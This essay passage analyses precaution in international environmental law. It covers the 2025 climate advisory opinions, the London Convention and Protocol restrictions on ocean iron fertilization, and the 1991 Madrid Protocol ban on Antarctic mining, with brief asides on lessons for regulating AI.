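A peremptory norm protecting the wetlands might have changed the outcome of the Danube dispute. Hungary lost in 1997 largely because it had signed a treaty to build the dams, and such a norm might have made that treaty void. Neither side argued that environmental law had produced a new peremptory norm, so the judges did not have to consider the point.

The Inter-American judges were not unanimous on some of their most ambitious holdings, as I-CONnect notes, and commentators have disagreed about the result. One contributor to Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, calls the peremptory norm the "most legally audacious" part of the opinion in terms of the formal sources of law. *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (2026), on the same blog, welcomes it as one of several "structural shifts" in environmental law.

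The main objection is that the Inter-American Court, as a regional court, cannot make a norm peremptory on its own. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that nobody may depart from it. Neither the United States nor Canada has even ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the court interprets. Defenders of the norm can point out that the other peremptory norms protect people who need a habitable planet, and that the judges described the climate emergency as an existential threat to humankind, as Verfassungsblog (2025) reports. This is a good reason for states to accept the norm, but it does not show that they have. Three weeks after the court's opinion, the International Court of Justice listed the law most directly relevant to climate change and included no such norm.

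The norm, if it exists, covers harm that is grave and lasting, but it is unclear how probable that harm must be before the prohibition applies. A government accused of breaking it would presumably reply that nobody had shown the damage to be irreversible. If judges extended the norm to conduct that only might cause such harm, they would create a stricter rule than Principle 15, with no exception for cost and no way for states to agree otherwise.

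### The International Court of Justice

In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences follow if they fail. The court answered on 23 July 2025. *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) discusses precaution at three points and gives it a different role at each.

In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice named precaution among the guiding principles for interpreting and applying the main rules. The inclusion was meaningful, because the court left out the polluter-pays principle on the grounds that the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. Precaution does appear in the climate treaties, beginning with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which borrows most of the wording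 of Principle 15.

The opinions did not treat precaution as a standalone obligation under those treaties. A claimant has to start from a duty, such as the Paris Agreement's duty to prepare national climate plans of the highest possible ambition, and can then use precaution to argue for a strict reading of it. A government that set a weak target because one estimate of future warming was uncertain would struggle to defend it, but it would be in breach of the duty on targets, not of precaution.

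In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice gave precaution a stronger role in customary law, as part of the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court said this duty applies even "where no harm has yet been caused" if there is a risk of significant harm in the future. States must also consider the long-term risks of their current activities. Like the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2024, the court measured risk by probability and severity together. The existence of a risk must be assessed objectively, so a government cannot settle the question by announcing that it sees none.

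Their paragraphs on precaution distinguish two levels of evidence. Where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, states "are required" to take appropriate preventive measures. Where the science is uncertain, the wording is weaker, and states "should" not refrain from prevention or delay it. But the judges then adopted the seabed opinion's test of plausible indications and its view that precaution is part of due diligence, and applied both to the general duty of prevention. They concluded that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out what conduct the duty requires.

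Suppose the waterproofing spray that harmed fish eggs in three of four laboratory studies enters a river that crosses a border. If a court thinks the three studies are reliable evidence of a risk of significant harm, the government upstream has to take preventive measures. If the court thinks they are only plausible indications of that risk, the government must not ignore them. It might have to pay for the field study, warn its neighbour, or restrict the spray near the water in the meantime. The opinion does not specify which of these the government should choose, or how a court should decide which kind of evidence it has.

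Other parts of the opinion make it harder for a government to use its own ignorance as an excuse. Due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. The *Pulp Mills* judgment had required impact assessments for industrial projects, and the judges treated this as one example of a wider rule that states must assess environmental risks. A rich country that chose not to look would have trouble defending its failure to act on the grounds that it lacked the science, though that defence may excuse a poor country that cannot obtain or use it.

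The judges applied caution to remedies for climate change as well as to emissions. They expect states to use readily available technologies against a known risk, but where a technology "poses further risks", states should use it with prudence and caution.

### Evidence that governments had already approved

None of the three courts had to decide whether climate change was real. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, has 195 member countries. Its experts review thousands of papers every five to seven years, and government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government would therefore struggle to dismiss those findings as speculation in court. No participant in the Hamburg proceedings challenged the authority of the reports, and the International Court of Justice recorded that participants agreed they were the best available science.

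The IPCC also quantifies uncertainty. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "virtually certain" for at least 99 per cent, and it states separately how much confidence it has in a finding. Judges could therefore see which findings were firm. The IPCC's reports state that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, that surface temperatures in 2011–2020 were 1.1°C above those of the late nineteenth century, and that the ocean has become 26 per cent more acidic since the start of the industrial era.

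From this evidence the International Court of Justice concluded that the build-up of greenhouse gases "is causing" significant harm, and it called the risk to the climate system "indisputably established". It gave this as its reason for setting a single demanding standard of care for climate change. The strictest part of the opinion therefore rests on prevention rather than precaution. Even without the opinion's references to precaution, states would probably still owe stringent diligence on emissions.

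The word "stringent" in these opinions should therefore not be applied to a harm that scientists dispute. The International Court of Justice wrote that diligence becomes more demanding where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. A state facing thin evidence presumably has a less demanding duty, unless the possible harm is severe enough to offset its low probability. The judges left room for that argument by combining probability with severity, but they did not need to develop it for climate change.

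Some of the climate evidence was less firm. The IPCC had only medium confidence that rising seas pose an existential threat to some small islands and low-lying coasts. The Hamburg judges quoted this finding, including the qualifier, but a few paragraphs later wrote without it that climate change "represents an existential threat". The judges were therefore willing to take a grave but uncertain danger seriously, though they also had a large body of undisputed findings and an institution whose job was to assess how certain the findings were. A court ruling on a new chemical will usually have only the experts each side has hired.

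### Legal status after 2025

Until 2025 the International Court of Justice had said only that precaution "may be relevant" to one river treaty. Its climate opinion that year adopted the central idea of the seabed opinion, that precaution is part of due diligence, and applied it far beyond the seabed. Every state has a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, including states that never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. In the court's view, a state that disregards plausible indications of such harm fails to meet that duty. The court's opinion is not binding, but this reading of due diligence no longer depends only on an eleven-judge opinion about seabed mining.

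The judges still did not declare precaution a customary rule of its own, although in the same opinion they described the duty to cooperate as a rule "whose customary character has been established". For precaution they used only the verb "guides", and they wrote "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, which avoided the old dispute over the two terms. The omission probably matters little for pollution that crosses borders, because the duty of prevention applies anyway, but it matters more to anyone who wants to use precaution outside that duty, where there is no customary obligation for it to guide. Whether precaution applies to AI at all is a separate question.

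French's complaint that the 2011 opinion dropped Principle 15's requirement of "serious or irreversible" damage also remains unanswered. The judges quoted Principle 15 and the seabed wording in consecutive paragraphs but did not reconcile them. The duty of prevention applies to "significant" harm, which is a lower threshold than serious harm. It is not clear which of these levels a suspected risk must reach before a state has to respond. The judges might have settled this by explaining the words "where applicable", but they did not explain them.

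The opinions also did not reverse the burden of proof for risky activities. The closest statement came from the International Court of Justice, which said that a state outside the climate treaties has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary obligations if it does not cooperate with the treaty members in an equivalent way. This burden requires a government to defend its climate policy as a whole, and the opinions contain no rule that a company must prove its product safe.

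*Request for an Advisory Opinion*, a case note on the Hamburg opinion, argues that the opinion matters because it confirmed that states have climate duties from sources other than the climate treaties. The International Court of Justice agreed that such duties exist, rejecting several governments' argument that the treaties were a complete and carefully balanced bargain that displaced the general rules. For precaution, this means that a specialised treaty with modest obligations does not by itself relieve its members of the general duty to take uncertain risks into account.

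On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a Vanuatu-led resolution on the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. According to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), the resolution welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", and the Assembly rejected two proposed amendments. Because the resolution refers to "existing" law, most states have endorsed the opinion as a description of duties they already had, which is useful evidence that they regard those duties as law.

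The General Assembly vote has limits as evidence. The resolution is non-binding, as Arab News reports in *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026), and its sponsors softened the text under pressure from large emitters, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026). The United States had reportedly pressed Vanuatu to withdraw it, according to Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*. A vote for a climate resolution also does not show what a government thinks about precaution against less certain harms. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) notes that the Assembly has arranged for a follow-up report in 2027.

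A fourth opinion is pending. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights to clarify African states' obligations to their people in the climate crisis, and allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) expects an answer in 2027. In February 2026 the Sabin Center (2026), a climate law centre at Columbia University, sent the court a brief on how climate science can help it assess those obligations.

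## How did states restrict ocean fertilization before its harm was shown?

In 2007, a Californian company announced that it would pour iron into the Pacific to make the sea take up more carbon dioxide. Governments had far less evidence about this practice than the judges in the climate cases, who could rely on decades of measurements. Over the next six years, the members of two linked treaties on dumping at sea agreed to allow the practice only for research, although nobody had shown that it would do serious damage.

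### What scientists knew in 2007

Ocean fertilization means adding nutrients to the sea so that more plankton grows. The oceanographer John Martin developed the best-known version, which uses iron, in 1990. A ship releases dissolved iron into its wake, and microscopic algae take up carbon dioxide as they multiply (Vivian and Del Savio, 2024, *The London Convention and Protocol*). Tiny animals eat some of the algae and turn them back into carbon dioxide and water. The rest die and sink, carrying their carbon into deeper water. Other versions use nitrogen or phosphorus, or pipes that bring up nutrient-rich deep water.

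By 2007 scientists had fertilized small patches of open sea several times and knew that iron could make algae bloom. They did not know how much of the algae's carbon would sink or how long it would stay down, and they could only predict the effects of repeatedly fertilizing large areas. The International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties' meetings, lists harmful algal blooms, loss of oxygen and changes in which species thrive among the possible dangers on its web page *Marine geoengineering*. Vanuatu told the treaty members in 2009 that fertilization could alter marine ecosystems uncontrollably.

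The technique therefore already existed, and only its large-scale use was hypothetical. Anyone who cites this case to support banning AI capabilities that nobody has built has to account for that difference.

The company, Planktos, planned to release iron off the Galápagos Islands in June 2007 and later near the Canaries. Vivian and Del Savio describe the project as commercial, and firms in this business hoped to sell carbon credits to people wanting to offset their emissions. A firm paid per tonne of carbon has a reason to fertilize as much sea as it can, so governments had to consider fertilization over large areas from the start.

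### The dumping treaties

The London Convention of 1972 was one of the first global treaties to protect the sea. Its members adopted the London Protocol in 1996 to modernise the Convention and eventually replace it. Both are in force, and their members meet together every year.

The Convention originally banned ships from dumping a list of substances and let governments license the dumping of most other things. In 1983 the members called for a halt to dumping radioactive waste until experts had reported. Two years later they extended the halt until studies of its wider political, legal, economic and social aspects were complete, so a scientific finding that the risk was low would not have been enough to lift it. In 1990 they extended the moratorium to repositories under the seabed that ships could reach from above, and in 1993 they replaced it with a comprehensive ban, which took effect in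 February 1994.

The members also adopted resolution LDC.44(14) in 1991, a year before the Rio conference, making precaution a general policy. That resolution was the basis for Article 3 of the 1996 Protocol, the precaution clause, which, unlike Principle 15, sets no minimum level of harm.

The Protocol also replaced the Convention's list of forbidden materials with a "reverse list", which forbids all dumping except of listed materials, such as dredged mud, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships. A factory that wants to dump a new chemical at sea must now persuade governments to add it to the list, whereas under the Convention opponents had to persuade governments to forbid it. This reverses the burden of proof for a whole class of activity, but materials can still be added. In 2006, after an assessment of risks and benefits, the members added carbon dioxide stored in rock beneath the seabed.

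But Planktos could argue that it was not dumping. Neither treaty counts placing material in the sea as dumping if the purpose is something other than mere disposal and the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims. The company wanted the algae to use the iron, so disposal was not its purpose. Iron sulphate was not on the Convention's list of forbidden substances either. The treaties therefore restricted the project only if it conflicted with their aims, and that depended on harm that scientists could not yet measure.

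### From a statement of concern to a research-only rule

Greenpeace first raised ocean fertilization with the Convention's scientists in 1999, and the members decided to monitor the research. In 2007 the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation union IUCN submitted papers about the Planktos plan. According to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, the treaties' scientific advisers then issued a "Statement of Concern", which the members endorsed that November. The members agreed that the treaties covered ocean fertilization, urged states to use the utmost caution, and considered large-scale operations unjustified given what was then known.

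Planktos dropped its project in early 2008 because environmentalists opposed it. The research-only rule came months later, so it did not stop the company.

In May 2008, members of another treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, adopted decision IX/16, which cited the precautionary approach. It asked governments to ensure that no fertilization took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, including an assessment of the risks, and a "global, transparent and effective" control mechanism. The only exception was for small-scale research in coastal waters, which usually receive plenty of iron from the land, but researchers are most interested in open-ocean regions that lack it. A leaked US embassy cable on WikiLeaks (2008) reports that many people saw the decision as a de facto moratorium, although it was not legally binding, and that some oceanographers complained it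 could restrict research.

On 31 October 2008, after intense debate, the parties to the London Convention and Protocol adopted resolution LC-LP.1. They agreed that, given the present state of knowledge, governments should allow no ocean fertilization except "legitimate scientific research". To fit this within the existing treaties, they treated research as placing material for a purpose other than disposal, so it may go ahead if it passes a case-by-case assessment. They treated any other fertilization as contrary to the treaties' aims, and therefore as dumping. The Protocol prohibits dumping any material that is not on its "reverse list", and iron is not on it.

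The exception had no coastal limit, so it was more useful to oceanographers than the one in decision IX/16. But like the decision, the resolution wasn't binding. In 2009 the members were still considering eight possible next steps, from another statement of concern to a new article in the Protocol. One was a resolution interpreting the treaties, which suggests that the members did not think the 2008 text had settled what the treaties meant.

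### How a proposal passes the test

The members adopted an assessment framework in October 2010 so that governments could tell research from business. If a university wants to spread iron over a patch of the Southern Ocean, its government first checks, under IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)* (2010), whether the main intention is to stimulate plankton growth. The definition of ocean fertilization excludes ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs.

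The government then checks whether the project has "proper scientific attributes". The team has to state a hypothesis, explain why it could not get the answer in another way, accept peer review and commit to publishing the results. Economic interests should not influence the experiment, and nobody should make money directly from it or its outcome. The university may still pay a contractor for the ship, and a researcher may later profit from a patent. But a company that intended to sell carbon credits for the bloom would fail this check, however good its science was. A proposal that fails cannot go further without revision.

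A proposal that passes then goes to an environmental assessment. The team describes the site, including its currents, oxygen levels and vulnerable species. It predicts where the iron will go and what effects it will have, estimates how likely and how large any harm would be, and states how uncertain those estimates are. It also needs plans for monitoring and for dealing with surprises. The government may stop the assessment early if unacceptable effects look likely. Any approval should cover a limited period and region, and the government should publish the supporting documents.

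National governments issue the permit, not an international body. Several may have a say, because one may have registered the ship, another may own the port where it loads the iron, and a third may be paying. They are supposed to choose one government to lead and to consult countries that the experiment might affect. This keeps the system cheap, but it also means that a government may be judging its own scientists. The commentary *LC/LP Agrees on Ocean Fertilization Assessment Framework* (2010) noted that the framework appeared to fill a gap, but that the Biodiversity Convention's members still required an effective governance mechanism.

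### Two iron experiments

The first serious test came in early 2009, before the framework was ready, when the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany and India's National Institute of Oceanography ran an iron experiment called LOHAFEX in the Southern Ocean, far from any coast. Germany had hosted the Biodiversity Convention meeting that adopted decision IX/16 the year before, and its environment ministry objected. The research ministry made the scientists wait at sea while reviewers assessed the plan, then let them go ahead.

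The iron produced a bloom, but small grazing animals ate much of it and little carbon sank. The treaties' scientific advisers heard about the results that May, and in November the members set up a way to share assessments of such projects. The process worked roughly as the 2008 resolution intended, since a government took advice and allowed a noncommercial experiment that added to shared knowledge. But the government also overrode the coastal limit in decision IX/16.

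The second test of the restrictions came in July 2012, when they failed to stop the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation from releasing about 120 tons of an iron compound in international waters off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago on Canada's west coast. Russ George, who had run Planktos, took part. The company hoped that the plankton would feed salmon, but this purpose did not exempt the project, because the definition of fertilization covers any attempt to stimulate plankton growth, whatever the intended benefit. The project had not gone through the assessment framework. Canada reported the incident to the treaty members that autumn, and they issued another statement of concern.

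Vivian and Del Savio say the release was possible because the framework was not binding, but this is only part of the explanation. A binding treaty would still apply to governments, and a government can stop a boat only if it has its own law against the release and learns about the plan in time.

### The 2013 amendment

In April 2013 Australia, Nigeria and South Korea proposed making the rule binding. The United States and Japan had earlier backed a narrower text about ocean fertilization alone, but on 18 October 2013 the Protocol's members adopted one that they could extend to other techniques. IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013) opens by recalling that members are obliged to apply a precautionary approach, and expresses concern about "potential widespread, long-lasting or severe impacts". The members thus treated precaution as a duty they already had. But Article 3 did not require them to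 choose a research-only rule over, say, a cap on the area that each project could fertilize.

The amendment defines marine geoengineering as deliberate, potentially harmful intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes. Governments must forbid any such activity listed in a new Annex 4, unless the annex allows permits for it. Ocean fertilization is the only activity listed so far, and governments may permit it only as legitimate research.

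Under the assessment in Annex 5, the government "shall not" consider a project further if there is too little information to determine its likely effects. This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must supply enough information for the government to find that pollution will be prevented or kept to a minimum as far as practicable. The applicant does not have to prove that the iron is harmless.

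Sabin Center's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that the text of the amendment covers only the activities listed in Annex 4. A new kind of geoengineering is therefore not covered until governments list it, whereas a new kind of waste is forbidden until they do. IMO's web page describes Annex 4 differently, as a "positive list" of techniques, of which only those proven safe may proceed.

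The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two thirds of the Protocol's members. That meant 30 states around the time of adoption, when the Protocol had 44 members, and more have joined since. The United Kingdom was the first to accept, in 2016, according to Maritime Professional's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016). By 2025 only eight others had followed: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Nigeria and South Korea, which had proposed the amendment with Australia, had not accepted it.

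Until it enters into force, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply. Even if it does, it will not bind the United States, which belongs to the Convention but has never ratified the Protocol. Slow ratification is a common problem with the Protocol. A 2009 amendment that lets states export carbon dioxide for burial had only six ratifications by 2019, when the members agreed that states could apply it provisionally.

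### Extending the rule to other techniques

Since 2022 the members have focused on four other ideas. Ocean alkalinity enhancement adds alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Biomass sinking deposits seaweed or crop waste in the deep sea. Particles or foams on the sea surface would reflect sunlight back into space, and marine cloud brightening would do the same by spraying sea salt into low clouds.

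In 2023 the members stated that each of the four techniques could have widespread, long-lasting or severe harmful effects, and that there was considerable uncertainty about them. They concluded that everything except legitimate research "should be deferred" (IMO, 2023). The reasoning is the same as in 2008, but "deferred" is softer than the 2008 wording, "not be allowed".

In 2024 a group of lawyers from member states drafted a resolution that would have extended the research-only rule to alkalinity enhancement, biomass sinking and reflective particles. Compliance would have been voluntary, according to Sabin Center's *Upcoming Developments in International Governance of Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024). The draft, in the London Convention's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024), has square brackets around wording the group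 had not settled. The lawyers disagreed on whether commercial projects "should not be allowed" or "should be deferred", and on whether the 2008 and 2010 resolutions "apply" to all Convention members or only "remain relevant". The 2024 meeting ended with a statement instead of a resolution, and the members went back to refining their definitions of the techniques.

According to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the members noted that by 2025 the number of activities, including commercial ones, was growing. They agreed to try again to draft a resolution and to look for a common interpretation of the condition that nobody should gain financially from an experiment, which suggests that they read it differently. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) reports that countries have proposed adding alkalinity enhancement, biomass and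 surface reflection to the binding list, and that cloud brightening is still under consideration. The working group was due to report in October 2026.

The case for removing carbon dioxide has become stronger. Webb (2026), in *New National Academies of Sciences' Report on Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal*, cites a UN forecast that warming will probably pass 1.5°C within a decade, and argues that the world has to expand carbon removal while cutting emissions. Some researchers doubt that a dumping treaty is the right way to regulate carbon removal at sea. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) proposes a new authority under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

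### Did the rules hold back research?

Critics say the restrictions held back research. Scientists ran about a dozen iron experiments in the open sea between 1993 and 2009, and almost none in the decade that followed. Governments restricted fertilization because they knew too little about it, but only experiments can supply the missing knowledge. Requiring applicants to predict the effects of a large experiment may block the most important research if only a large experiment could reveal those effects. The condition about financial gain also turns away companies, which may be the only ones willing to pay for ships.

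Defenders can answer that the members never wanted to stop research. The UN General Assembly encouraged further study of iron fertilization in 2007, and the members recalled this when they adopted the 2013 amendment. Scientists can work up from small experiments to larger ones, using the monitoring results from each to assess the next. Australia and New Zealand argued in 2009 that experiments needed unequivocal legal certainty. When protesters object, a scientist with a permit is in a stronger position than one with no rules to point to.

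The long gap after 2009 is weak evidence for the critics, because LOHAFEX had shown how little carbon might sink and because expeditions to the Southern Ocean are expensive. But the German scientists' wait at sea shows that the rules could cause trouble even for a project that met them. Decision IX/16, with its coastal limit, probably caused more of this trouble than the London resolution did. How much any lost research matters also depends on how promising the technique is, and it matters more as the world falls behind on cutting emissions.

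### What made the restriction workable

Ocean fertilization was easier to restrict because the forbidden act was easy to describe as putting material into the sea from a ship to make plankton grow. Fertilizer washing off farmland also feeds plankton, but farmers do not intend it, so the rule does not cover runoff. Intention is often hard to prove, but a company that wants investors or carbon credits has to advertise its work. Satellites can also detect a large bloom, though only after the iron is in the water.

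The members could respond to Planktos within months, without negotiating a new treaty, because they already met every year, had scientific advisers and had accepted precaution as a duty. By contrast, the binding amendment is still not in force 13 years after its adoption. Most of the practical effect has come from governments agreeing on how to apply rules they already had.

The research exception gave governments that wanted to keep studying the ocean a reason to accept the rule, and it let scientists collect evidence that could one day justify lifting the rule. The exception works because a small patch of iron is much less dangerous than a large one. An AI ban could not copy it so easily, since researchers may have to create a dangerous capability before they can study it.

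Finally, hardly anyone wanted to fertilize the ocean. Planktos had given up before the 2008 resolution, and no large industry or national economy depended on fertilization. Governments gave up little by agreeing to the rule, which helps explain why a non-binding text mostly held, with the release off Haida Gwaii as the conspicuous exception. Companies are now pursuing alkalinity enhancement and biomass sinking, and they will lose income if the members extend the ban on financial gain to their experiments.

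## How was mining in Antarctica banned before anyone had begun it?

No company has ever opened a mine or an oil well in Antarctica. In 1988 governments agreed on a treaty that would have allowed mining there under strict conditions, but in 1991 they banned it outright. Scientific uncertainty had less to do with the ban than one might expect, although it looks like a clear example of states acting early against an uncertain danger.

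### From company enquiries to a minerals convention

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 to keep the continent peaceful and open to scientists. Seven of them claim parts of Antarctica, some of the claims overlap, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none. The treaty froze the claims without settling them, so nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Decisions require a consensus of the Consultative Parties, which are the original signatories and other parties that do substantial research there.

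The treaty contains no rules on minerals, which became a problem once companies showed an interest. By 1969 governments had received at least three enquiries about prospecting, according to *Polar Prospects* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. A country that licensed a survey in territory it claimed would have provoked the states that rejected the claim, and a US licence there would have provoked the claimant. In 1975 a Texan firm asked the US State Department for permission to prospect in two Antarctic seas, but the department did not grant it.

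*Mining and "World Park Antarctica", 1982-1991* (Jackson and Boyce, 2011) recounts a failed attempt in 1975 to ban mining and declare a "World Park". In 1977 the Consultative Parties instead urged voluntary restraint, in effect a moratorium, while they worked towards agreed rules. They dealt with fish and krill first because fleets were already catching them. In 1981 they agreed to negotiate on minerals, and talks began the next year. On 2 June 1988, in Wellington, 33 countries completed the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), usually called CRAMRA.

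CRAMRA left mining possible but did not promote it. Article 3 prohibited all mineral activity outside the convention. Under Article 4, no activity could go ahead without enough information for an informed judgement about its effects. The responsible bodies also had to judge that the activity would not cause significant harm to air, water, wildlife or climate, that safe technology existed, and that someone could monitor the site and respond to accidents.

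Suppose a company suspected there was copper under a ridge on the Antarctic Peninsula. With a state as its sponsor, it could have surveyed the site and drilled up to 25 metres deep without an approved management scheme. To explore further, it would have needed such a scheme, and it could not have applied for a permit until a separate protocol on liability was in force for its sponsor. If the mine had polluted a bay, the company would have had to pay even if it had not been careless, with narrow exceptions such as an extraordinary natural disaster.

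### Australia and France refuse

CRAMRA could not enter into force without the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven claimants, so any one of the nine could block it. On 22 May 1989 Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a ban instead. He admitted it would be hard to persuade other countries, according to *In brief*, a New Zealand newspaper item from the next day. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August.

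Other governments were angry, since Australia had taken part in the consensus on CRAMRA. In July 1989 a British minister told Parliament that his government still thought the convention "offered the best means of protecting the Antarctic environment" and intended to ratify it, as Hansard's *HC Deb 12 July 1989 vol 156 cc549-50W* (1989) records. In September that year the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the negotiators could have reached a fundamentally different compromise, but they reached one two years later.

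New Zealand was the first to change its position, setting aside ratification in February 1990, a decision that Hawke (1990) publicly applauded. When the Consultative Parties met in Chile that November, they gave up discussing the liability rules because too few of them still supported CRAMRA. The convention allowed no permit applications until those rules were in force, so abandoning the discussions would have blocked mining even if every state had ratified. Japan dropped its support at about the same time.

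By April 1991 the negotiators had drafted a protocol to the Antarctic Treaty that included a ban on mining. In June the United States asked for more time to consider how states could amend it (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 June 1991 vol 193 cc497-8W*, 1991). President George H. W. Bush dropped the American objection in July. The parties adopted the protocol in Madrid on 4 October 1991 and agreed to keep the existing restraints on mining until it took effect. It did so on 14 January 1998, after all 26 countries that had been Consultative Parties in 1991 had ratified it.

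### What the ban covers and how states could lift it

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol, reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The parties agreed that harvesting ice did not count as a mineral activity, so Article 7 would not stop a company from towing icebergs away for drinking water, though the protocol's other rules would still apply.

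The exception for research depends on purpose, because a geologist studying the continent's history and a prospector looking for copper may run the same seismic survey. CRAMRA's definition of prospecting included geological and geophysical investigations that scientists also carry out. A government can therefore learn a good deal about what lies under the ice without openly breaking the Madrid Protocol's ban.

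The mining ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Division, which runs Australia's polar programme, calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. It comes from Article 25, which lets any Consultative Party request a conference to review how the protocol is working after the protocol has been in force for 50 years. The ban continues whether or not anyone requests a conference.

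Until 2048, states can lift the ban only if all the Consultative Parties agree. After that, a review conference could propose a change, but a majority of the parties would have to vote for it, including at least 20 (three quarters) of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Any seven of those 26 could therefore defeat the proposal. Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties would then have to ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 states. The proposal would also have to include a binding legal regime for deciding whether any mining was acceptable, and that regime would have to protect the positions of both the states that claim territory in Antarctica and those that reject the claims.

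Article 25 lets any party give notice to leave the protocol if a conference adopts a change that does not enter into force within three years. The party is free of the protocol two years after giving notice. If a conference voted in 2049 to allow mining and Australia refused to ratify the change, a country that wanted to mine could give notice in 2052 and leave in 2054. This exit clause probably helped to satisfy the Americans. But a lone state could not use it to start mining, because at least 20 of the 26 would first have to vote for mining. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups that lobbied for the ban, thinks the protocol is very unlikely to change in 2048 (ASOC's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*).

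### Did the ban rest on precaution?

The protocol's preamble and 27 articles don't mention the precautionary approach or principle. Neither do the negotiators' final report and the Final Act they signed, both reprinted in *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, a chapter of the treaty system's handbook. The idea was already available to the negotiators, although they finished eight months before the Rio conference. Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, all represented in Madrid, had accepted a precautionary approach for the North Sea in 1987.

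Some of the protocol's general rules resemble precaution. Under Article 3, states must plan activities using sufficient information, monitor for unforeseen effects, and change or stop activities that threaten unacceptable harm. These rules govern research stations and tourism, whereas Article 7 bans mining regardless of how much is known about its effects.

The politicians who proposed the ban mostly did not argue from scientific doubt either. Hawke and Rocard said that mining was incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment. The Australian Antarctic Division's *20th anniversary of the Hawke Government's action to protect Antarctica* quotes a later minister as saying Hawke believed that mining there would "always be catastrophically dangerous". That is an argument for prevention rather than precaution, because it assumes the danger is certain. Hawke came closer to precaution in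 a speech held in PM Transcripts, the archive of Australian prime ministers' statements. He warned that upsetting Antarctica's delicate balance "could threaten" dramatic changes to the world, and concluded that states should never put the continent at risk by mining.

States were also restricting something people already knew how to do, as with ocean fertilization. In the 1980s companies were running mines in Arctic Alaska, Canada, Sweden and the Soviet Union, and oil firms were drilling in seas that froze in winter. Oil spills were known to kill birds, though nobody knew how badly one would affect the Antarctic coast.

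If precaution does not explain the ban, something else must. Disputes over sovereignty explain why governments wanted some rule, since an unregulated discovery could have set claimants against everyone else. But those disputes were decades old by 1989 and had already led the same governments to write CRAMRA, which would have regulated mining. Unlike CRAMRA, the ban did not require anyone to decide who could license a mine or profit from it.

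The timing of Hawke's decision fits the oil spills better. In early 1989 an Argentine ship, the *Bahia Paraiso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Hawke announced his decision two months after the Alaska spill. The accidents made the dangers of oil in polar regions vivid to voters, though a mining ban would not have prevented the Argentine ship from running aground.

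Darby (2023), in a University of Tasmania thesis, argues that groups outside government were mainly responsible for CRAMRA's defeat. This is plausible, because environmentalists had opposed the convention for years. According to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016), a commentary from an Australian security think tank, Hawke also went against his officials' advice and faced pressure from the leader of the opposition, John Howard. Campaigners needed to persuade only one claimant government, because its refusal was enough to block the convention.

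Governments gave up little by banning mining, because nobody had found a deposit worth mining and the Office of Technology Assessment did not expect an oil field or a metal mine for about three decades, if ever. This was already true while they were negotiating CRAMRA, so it cannot explain why they changed their minds, but it does explain why so few of them resisted the ban for long. If somebody had struck oil in the Ross Sea in 1985, Hawke would probably have failed.

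Support for the ban then spread from a few governments to all of them because they wanted consensus. CRAMRA had failed once Australia and France refused it, and the Consultative Parties had long feared being left without rules on mining. Developing countries at the UN were also questioning the Parties' right to run the continent, and from June 1991 any Consultative Party could demand a review of the Antarctic Treaty itself. Jackson (2018), in *Politics, Diplomacy, and the Creation of Antarctic Consensus*, uses the switch from CRAMRA to the ban as a case study and points out that consensus requires only that nobody formally objects. Governments that would have preferred CRAMRA could therefore accept the ban to avoid a split, even if they were not convinced that mining was wrong.

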